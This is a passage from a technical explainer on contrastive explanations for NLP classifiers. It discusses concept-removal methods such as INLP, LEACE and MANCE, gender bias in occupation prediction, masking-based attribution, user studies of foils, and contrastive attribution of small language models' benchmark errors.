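| paralegal | attorney | 9% | 62% | − | 0.804 |
| professor | teacher | 55% | 41% | + | 0.225 |
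| accountant | psychologist | 63% | 37% | + | 0.108 |
| nurse | physician | 9% | 47% | − | 0.084 |
| teacher | poet | 41% | 53% | − | 0.072 |

In all five pairs, the sign of the score matches the occupation with more men. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses gender to separate occupations that are otherwise alike. A larger gender gap does not always come with a larger score. Nurses and physicians differ by 38 percentage points and professors and teachers by only 14, yet the score for professors is almost three times as high.

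The first score is an average drop of 0.804. A pairwise probability can't exceed 1, so the average probability of "paralegal" against "attorney" is at most 0.196 after INLP. The classifier would therefore have given "attorney" the higher probability for most of the biographies it had labelled "paralegal". Either the classifier relied mostly on gender to choose between the two labels, or INLP removed more than gender.

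### When the concept classifier learns something else

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gave a reason to suspect the second explanation. INLP assumes that a classifier trained to predict gender finds the direction of gender. But if gender correlates with occupation, occupation also helps to predict gender, and the classifier will use both. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A standard linear classifier is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, and correlated features can widen that gap for the hardest cases.

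Suppose that in the invented example, men's biographies mention more legal work, so the gender classifier learns the direction $\mathbf{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ instead of $(0, 1, 0)$. For the attorney's biography, $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ is then 1. The score for "gender" rises from 0.231 to 0.377 against paralegal. Against DJ, it rises from 0.024 to 0.315, nearly all of it from legal work.

Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have had no effect. In one test, the concept was negation and the classifier was a RoBERTa model that judged whether MultiNLI hypotheses contradicted their premises. INLP eventually reduced the model to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried between negation and the label, except zero. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on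 negation.

Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. For biographies, they trained each round's gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, so that it couldn't use differences between occupations to predict gender. Jacovi and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. Even with this precaution, removing gender from BERT's representations took 300 classifiers and lowered accuracy at predicting occupations from 80.9% to 75.2%. In a simpler version based on word counts, the words whose weights changed most included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but also some with no obvious connection to gender.

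### When removal misses the concept

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, applied amnesic probing to inference problems whose answers depend only on how a replaced noun relates to the original and whether the context preserves or reverses the inference. For example, "some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply "no animals bark".

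Removing either feature, or both together, changed the accuracy of a RoBERTa-large model by less than half a point from 79.8%. Rozanova and colleagues then removed the correct answer from the representation. New linear classifiers could recover the answer only 40.6% of the time, down from 78.1%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The accuracy of a second RoBERTa model fell by 16.5 points.

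This is puzzling if the model's last stage is linear, because a linear layer that still gets 78% of the answers right is a linear classifier that recovers them. Either INLP missed a direction that the model used, or the last stage wasn't entirely linear. RoBERTa's standard classification head, for example, has a nonlinear step before its last layer. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few directions from a representation that stores the same information many times over.

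They also found that removing a few random directions did not affect accuracy, so the random control may be uninformative for a concept with only two or three values. Their alternative, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that INLP finds, much as the contrastive projection keeps only $\mathbf{u}$. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the answer or for the two features combined.

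Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removing a concept with changing it to its other value, for example from singular to plural. Using BERT and a subject–verb agreement task, they measured how fully each intervention changed its target and how little it disturbed another property. Changing the value was more reliable than removal at every layer. Linear methods did better in later layers, which is somewhat encouraging for a method that works only on the last layer.

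### More precise removal

Much of the damage INLP does to other information comes from the number of directions it deletes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced mean projection, which deletes only one direction for a two-valued concept, the difference between the average representations of the two groups. In that work, a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept, while changing the representations as little as possible on average.

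*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the original BERT experiments with all three methods. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy with nothing removed was 94.12%.

| Method | Grammatical dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
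|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

For two of the three properties, random removal hurt BERT more than INLP did, so INLP failed the control. Mean projection and LEACE passed it every time. They also did better than INLP when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct labels. For dependencies, accuracy recovered to about 97% with either method, compared with 87% for INLP.

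INLP's two failures are extreme cases. It made 779 projections for dependencies and 765 for fine parts of speech, but BERT's representation has only 768 dimensions, so the random control removed almost all of it. Both properties have more than 40 values. Gender and word overlap have only two, so INLP would normally need far fewer directions for them, though it may still need many, since it used 300 classifiers for gender in biographies. Jacovi and colleagues ran INLP "until convergence" and report neither the number of directions nor a random control.

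A better method wouldn't produce a single uncontested score either. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that retraining the last layer without regularization gives the same predictions for all projections that delete the same directions. If the layer stays frozen, as it must to explain an existing classifier, the predictions usually differ. Two methods can therefore both hide gender completely from linear classifiers and still give different values of $\delta$. INLP's result also depends on the coordinates because INLP is an orthogonal projection.

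As of late 2026, most recent progress has been on removing nonlinear information. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used a nonlinear classifier to find what remains of a concept, and moved each representation only in directions along which similar, unedited representations vary. For 39 combinations of language models and concepts, they measured how many points above guessing a new nonlinear classifier scored after removal. INLP left 15.6 points and the strongest version of MANCE left 0.1, each averaged over the 37 combinations where it did at most three points of damage to a control task. Gender in biographies was the hardest concept to remove from text. Amnesic probing remains in use, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that removal may be incomplete or may affect other concepts. MANCE's advantage in removing nonlinear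 information is of limited use for the contrast score, because the last layer can't read that information, and limiting the damage to everything else matters more.

### Which scores are in doubt

The SNLI scores for the hypothesis concept look the most doubtful. If INLP erased everything in the representation, the fact's lead over every foil would fall to zero and every pairwise probability to 0.5, ignoring any biases. A confident classifier starts near 1, so total erasure would give a $\delta$ of about 0.5 against both foils. The reported scores of 0.505 and 0.463 are consistent with total erasure but don't prove it, and a random control would have helped to rule it out. The near-zero scores on MultiNLI could instead understate the concept's importance, because Rozanova and colleagues saw almost no effect even from removing features that determine the answer.

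Erasure alone can't easily explain why the gender score is 0.804, well above an even split, or why the overlap scores differ sharply between foils. Correlated features could explain both. A biased concept classifier would also produce the match between scores and label shares that Jacovi and colleagues take as support. If the concept classifier learned to recognize men partly by recognizing attorneys, its direction would align with attorney over paralegal even if the occupation classifier ignored gender. The cosines would also have the same signs, so the signs are not an independent check.

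The negation scores avoid these problems because they don't involve INLP, but they come from only 180 rewritten sentences. For gender, Jacovi and colleagues also tried masking names and pronouns in the text instead of using INLP. Attorney was still the strongest foil for paralegal, but the score was far smaller.

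## Removing words, and whether naming a foil changes the explanation

Masking changes the text itself, so it needs no concept classifier. Jacovi and colleagues used it to score single words and pairs of adjacent words:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and compute the pairwise probability of the fact against the foil.
2. Replace one word, or two adjacent words, with the mask token, a placeholder for missing text.
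3. Run the classifier again and compute $\delta$.
4. Restore the text, repeat for every other word and pair, and rank them all by $\delta$.

A ten-word hypothesis has ten single words and nine adjacent pairs, so the ranking takes 20 runs, including the one on the full text. Adding more foils requires no more runs, because every run produces the logits of all the labels.

Masking a word is less likely to disrupt RoBERTa than deleting it, because RoBERTa was trained to fill in masked words. But that training may also let it infer the missing word from the rest of the text. If a biography says "she earned her degree", masking "she" may change little, because "her" gives the same information. The score measures what a word adds to the rest of the text, so two words that give the same information can both score near zero.

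### A planted cue

To check the method, Jacovi and colleagues planted a cue whose role they knew. They added a word to the start of every MultiNLI hypothesis, using one word for a chosen label and another for the other two labels. In the entailment version, entailed hypotheses began with "Indeed," and all others with "Though,". This prefix separates entailment from the other labels but can't help separate contradiction from neutral.

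They trained one classifier for each choice of label and masked the prefix in 10% of the training examples, so that the classifiers would be familiar with a missing prefix. Each classifier was more than 97% accurate, compared with 90.1% for the one trained on ordinary MultiNLI, so the classifiers evidently used the cue.

Jacovi and colleagues then ranked the words of the hypothesis in 1,000 examples. If the marked label was the fact or the foil, the prefix had to rank first. If it was neither, some other word had to. The method was right in 98.45% of cases when the prefix marked entailment, 96.9% when it marked contradiction and 96.1% when it marked neutral. (98.45% of 1,000 is not a whole number, so they presumably counted each example twice, once per foil.)

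They didn't score a non-contrastive method on the same test, but one could score at most two-thirds if the three labels are equally common. Such a method gives the same answer for both foils. When the classifier predicts the marked label, the prefix is the right answer both times. When it predicts another label, the prefix is right for only one foil, so any single answer is wrong for at least one. The test therefore shows that comparing two labels is worthwhile, but not that the projection is, since the projection leaves $\delta$ unchanged.

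The test is also fairly easy, because the cue is always in the same place and nearly always reliable, whereas the evidence in ordinary text is spread over many words. And when the marked label is neither fact nor foil, any word except the prefix counts as correct, even an irrelevant one.

Jacovi and colleagues also ranked foils for the prefix. The marked label came first in all six combinations they report, as expected. But the scores were small, between 0.017 and 0.106 for the marked label and below 0.01 for the other foil. The prefix was enough to identify the marked label, yet masking it barely changed the classifier's output, presumably because the rest of the text usually indicated the same label. So a small $\delta$ doesn't mean that the classifier ignores a cue.

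### Explaining mistakes

Jacovi and colleagues propose using the ranking to debug a classifier. When the foil is the dataset's label, the top-ranked phrase is the most likely cause of a mistake.

In one SNLI example, the premise describes three men in blue jerseys trying to score a goal in soccer. In the hypothesis, some men with jerseys are in a bar, watching a match. The classifier predicted neutral, which is wrong according to the dataset's label. Jacovi and colleagues consider "bar" a good reason to choose neutral over entailment, and they think the prediction may be right. They suggest that contrastive explanations could help find errors in a dataset's labels.

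In one BIOS example, the choice of foil changes the explanation. The text describes "a top medicine student" whose patient dies during her internship. The dataset's label is surgeon, but the classifier predicted physician. "Top medicine" ranked first when Jacovi and colleagues contrasted physician with all other occupations together, but "patients died" ranked first when they contrasted it with surgeon alone. This makes some sense, because surgeons study medicine too.

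It is less clear why a patient's death should favor physician over surgeon. The classifier may have learned an accidental pattern, and a debugging tool should reveal such patterns. But the text has about 100 words and therefore about 200 candidate phrases, and one of them has to rank first even if none matters much. Jacovi and colleagues don't give the scores, so we can't tell whether "patients died" scored well above the others.

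In the SNLI examples, the highlight computed without a foil usually matched one of the contrastive highlights, most often the one for the correct label. Jacovi and colleagues take this as a sign that an ordinary explanation may be an implicitly contrastive one. The softmax formula gives a reason to expect such matches:

$$p(y^*) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq y^*} e^{\,z_k - z_{y^*}}}$$

If one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, the fact's ordinary probability is almost equal to its pairwise probability against that rival, and the two rankings will mostly agree. When a classifier makes a mistake, the correct label is often the closest rival. Naming a foil should therefore matter most when the user asks about a label other than the closest rival, or when several rivals have substantial probability.

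These are selected examples, four from SNLI and three from BIOS. Jacovi and colleagues don't report how often naming a foil changes the top phrase across a whole dataset.

### Names and pronouns

The masking results for gender do cover a whole dataset. Jacovi and colleagues masked the names and pronouns in each biography and averaged $\delta$ over all the biographies for which the classifier predicted a given occupation. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

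| Fact | Foil | δ |
|---|---|---|
| paralegal | attorney | 10.5 |
| paralegal | accountant | 1.2 |
| interior designer | architect | 4.1 |
| nurse | physician | 3.5 |
| physician | nurse | −0.3 |
| attorney | paralegal | −0.2 |

The sign of these scores shows which label the factor favored, unlike with INLP. The classifier used names and pronouns far more to tell paralegals from attorneys than to tell them from accountants.

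Reversing fact and foil does not simply reverse the sign of the score, because the two averages cover different people. About 91% of the paralegals in BIOS are women, so their names and pronouns nearly all push the classifier the same way. Attorneys are 62% men and 38% women, so the effects can cancel. If masking lowered the pairwise probability of "attorney" by 1 point for each man and raised it by 2.2 points for each woman, the average score would be about −0.2. A score near zero may therefore be the average of larger effects on individuals.

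The paralegal score of 0.105 is also less than one-seventh of the 0.804 that Jacovi and colleagues got for the same pair by erasing the gender concept with INLP. Part of the gap may exist because masking leaves other clues to gender in the text. A biography without names or pronouns can still mention a women's college or work as an actress, and the encoder can infer gender from that. As the planted cue showed, masking one source of information has little effect when others remain. INLP acts after the encoder has combined all the clues, so the encoder cannot make up for what is removed.

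INLP may also have erased evidence about the occupation along with gender, which would inflate its score.

Names also carry information besides gender. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the surname Azevedo suggests a Portuguese background, so masking can remove information about ethnicity or nationality that INLP, trained on gender labels, would not target. This would tend to make the two methods harder to compare, but it can't easily explain why masking had the smaller effect.

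The true effect of gender may therefore lie between the two scores, though neither is a strict bound. It would help to run one further experiment that masks every gendered word and another that replaces "she" with "he" (and changes names to match) instead of masking. Jacovi and colleagues left a full comparison of removing and replacing factors to future work.

### Do foils help people?

Jacovi and colleagues argue that contrastive explanations suit people because people explain things contrastively themselves. They didn't test this on anyone, but two later studies tested parts of it.

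Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, contrasted predicted words instead of labels. A language model predicts the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so it has far more possible foils than a classifier. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to give most weight to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When the foil was "crying", the word "dog" became important, and when it was "walking", the important word was "stop".

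One of their methods, which is close to masking, erases an input word and measures how much the predicted word's score falls compared with the foil's. If the scores are logits, this is the drop in $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, without the sigmoid that turns it into $\delta$. Another method, gradient × input, estimates each word's effect from the model's gradients, so it doesn't need a separate run for every word.

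For their user study, Yin and Neubig recruited ten graduate students in machine learning and chose 20 pairs of easily confused words. Each student saw 40 sentences for each of ten pairs and guessed which of the two words GPT-2 had favored. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the sentences, so the students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right word. For each pair, they got either no explanation or one of four kinds. This produced 4,000 judgments, or 800 for each condition:

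| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, with foil | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 points with either method, or 12 to 13 more correct guesses out of 800. Yin and Neubig report both gains as statistically significant, using a model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. But if the judgments were independent, a difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so I would treat the gains as tentative. The rise in perceived usefulness for erasure is much larger. Even with a foil, the students did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when someone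 debugging a model most needs help.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, studied the explanations that people give. They asked crowd workers to highlight the words that explained the label in 100 BIOS biographies from five medical occupations. One group answered questions such as "why is this person a surgeon?", and another answered questions such as "why a surgeon rather than a physician?". Three people in each group annotated each biography.

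People highlighted four words on average when a foil was named and eight when there was none. In one surgeon's biography, for example, they highlighted "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" only when there was no foil. But the choice of words was otherwise similar, since annotators from different groups agreed about as well as annotators from the same group did.

Eberle and colleagues then compared these highlights with explanations of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through a network to divide an output score among the input words. They applied it to the label's logit and to the difference between the label's and the foil's logits. The two versions matched the human highlights about equally well, whether or not people were given a foil. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the overall differences were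 at most 0.06.

They conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, for three reasons:

- The instructions listed all five occupations, so people without a stated foil may have had one in mind anyway.
- For each comparison, Eberle and colleagues cut the model's list to the same length as the human one. The agreement score therefore can't reward a contrastive explanation for being shorter, which was the clearest effect of the foil on people.
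- The two groups had different instructions. Only the group with a foil had to leave out words that supported the other occupation, and only that group had to pass a pilot round that excluded people who agreed too little with the others. Either could have affected the results.

The occupations also matter, because words such as "dental" appeared in every dentist's biography and are a good explanation whatever the foil is. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset with hundreds of closely related labels might give different results.

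Yin and Neubig tested whether an explanation with a foil helps people predict a model's output, while Eberle and colleagues tested whether it looks more like an explanation a person would give. The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can help people make these predictions without resembling a human one.

The choice of foil may also matter. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. Some saw explanations that contrasted the AI's recommendation with the choice a layperson would probably make. They later got 47% of unaided questions right, against 39% for people who saw one-sided explanations. While using the AI, they were no more accurate than that group and followed the AI's bad advice about as often.

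### Failures of language models

Researchers still use the same logit difference to study newer models. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's output and a better token that could have replaced it. They then used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens.

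In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in a larger Qwen3 model, not in the smallest one.

Finding a foil was the main obstacle. Tan and colleagues required that the replacement token fix the answer and that the model clearly prefer the wrong token. They found usable pairs for only 17.0% of failures on a benchmark of agent tasks, about 20% on instruction following and on coding, and 40.7% on mathematics. Many mistakes don't result from a single token, so asking why the model chose one token rather than another isn't always a good way to explain them.

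When Tan and colleagues tried other plausible foils for 12 failures, about 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same on average, so the foil changed part of the explanation but not most of it. In a separate test on 60 failures, masking the highest-ranked tokens, 1.7 on average, was enough to make the model stop predicting the wrong token. This shows that those tokens mattered, but it doesn't show that the model then predicted the right one. Tan and colleagues also don't report how often masking random tokens would have worked.

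Two annotators judged that the input tokens alone showed what had gone wrong in most of the usable failures in instruction following, agent tasks and coding. In their view, the model had most often given too little weight to a relevant word. Many mathematics errors stayed unexplained, even after Tan and colleagues traced the influence of tokens from layer to layer. In one, the model had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20. It wrote "1.4" and then 0 instead of 1. The error probably came from how the model did the calculation, which a ranking of the words in the question can't show.
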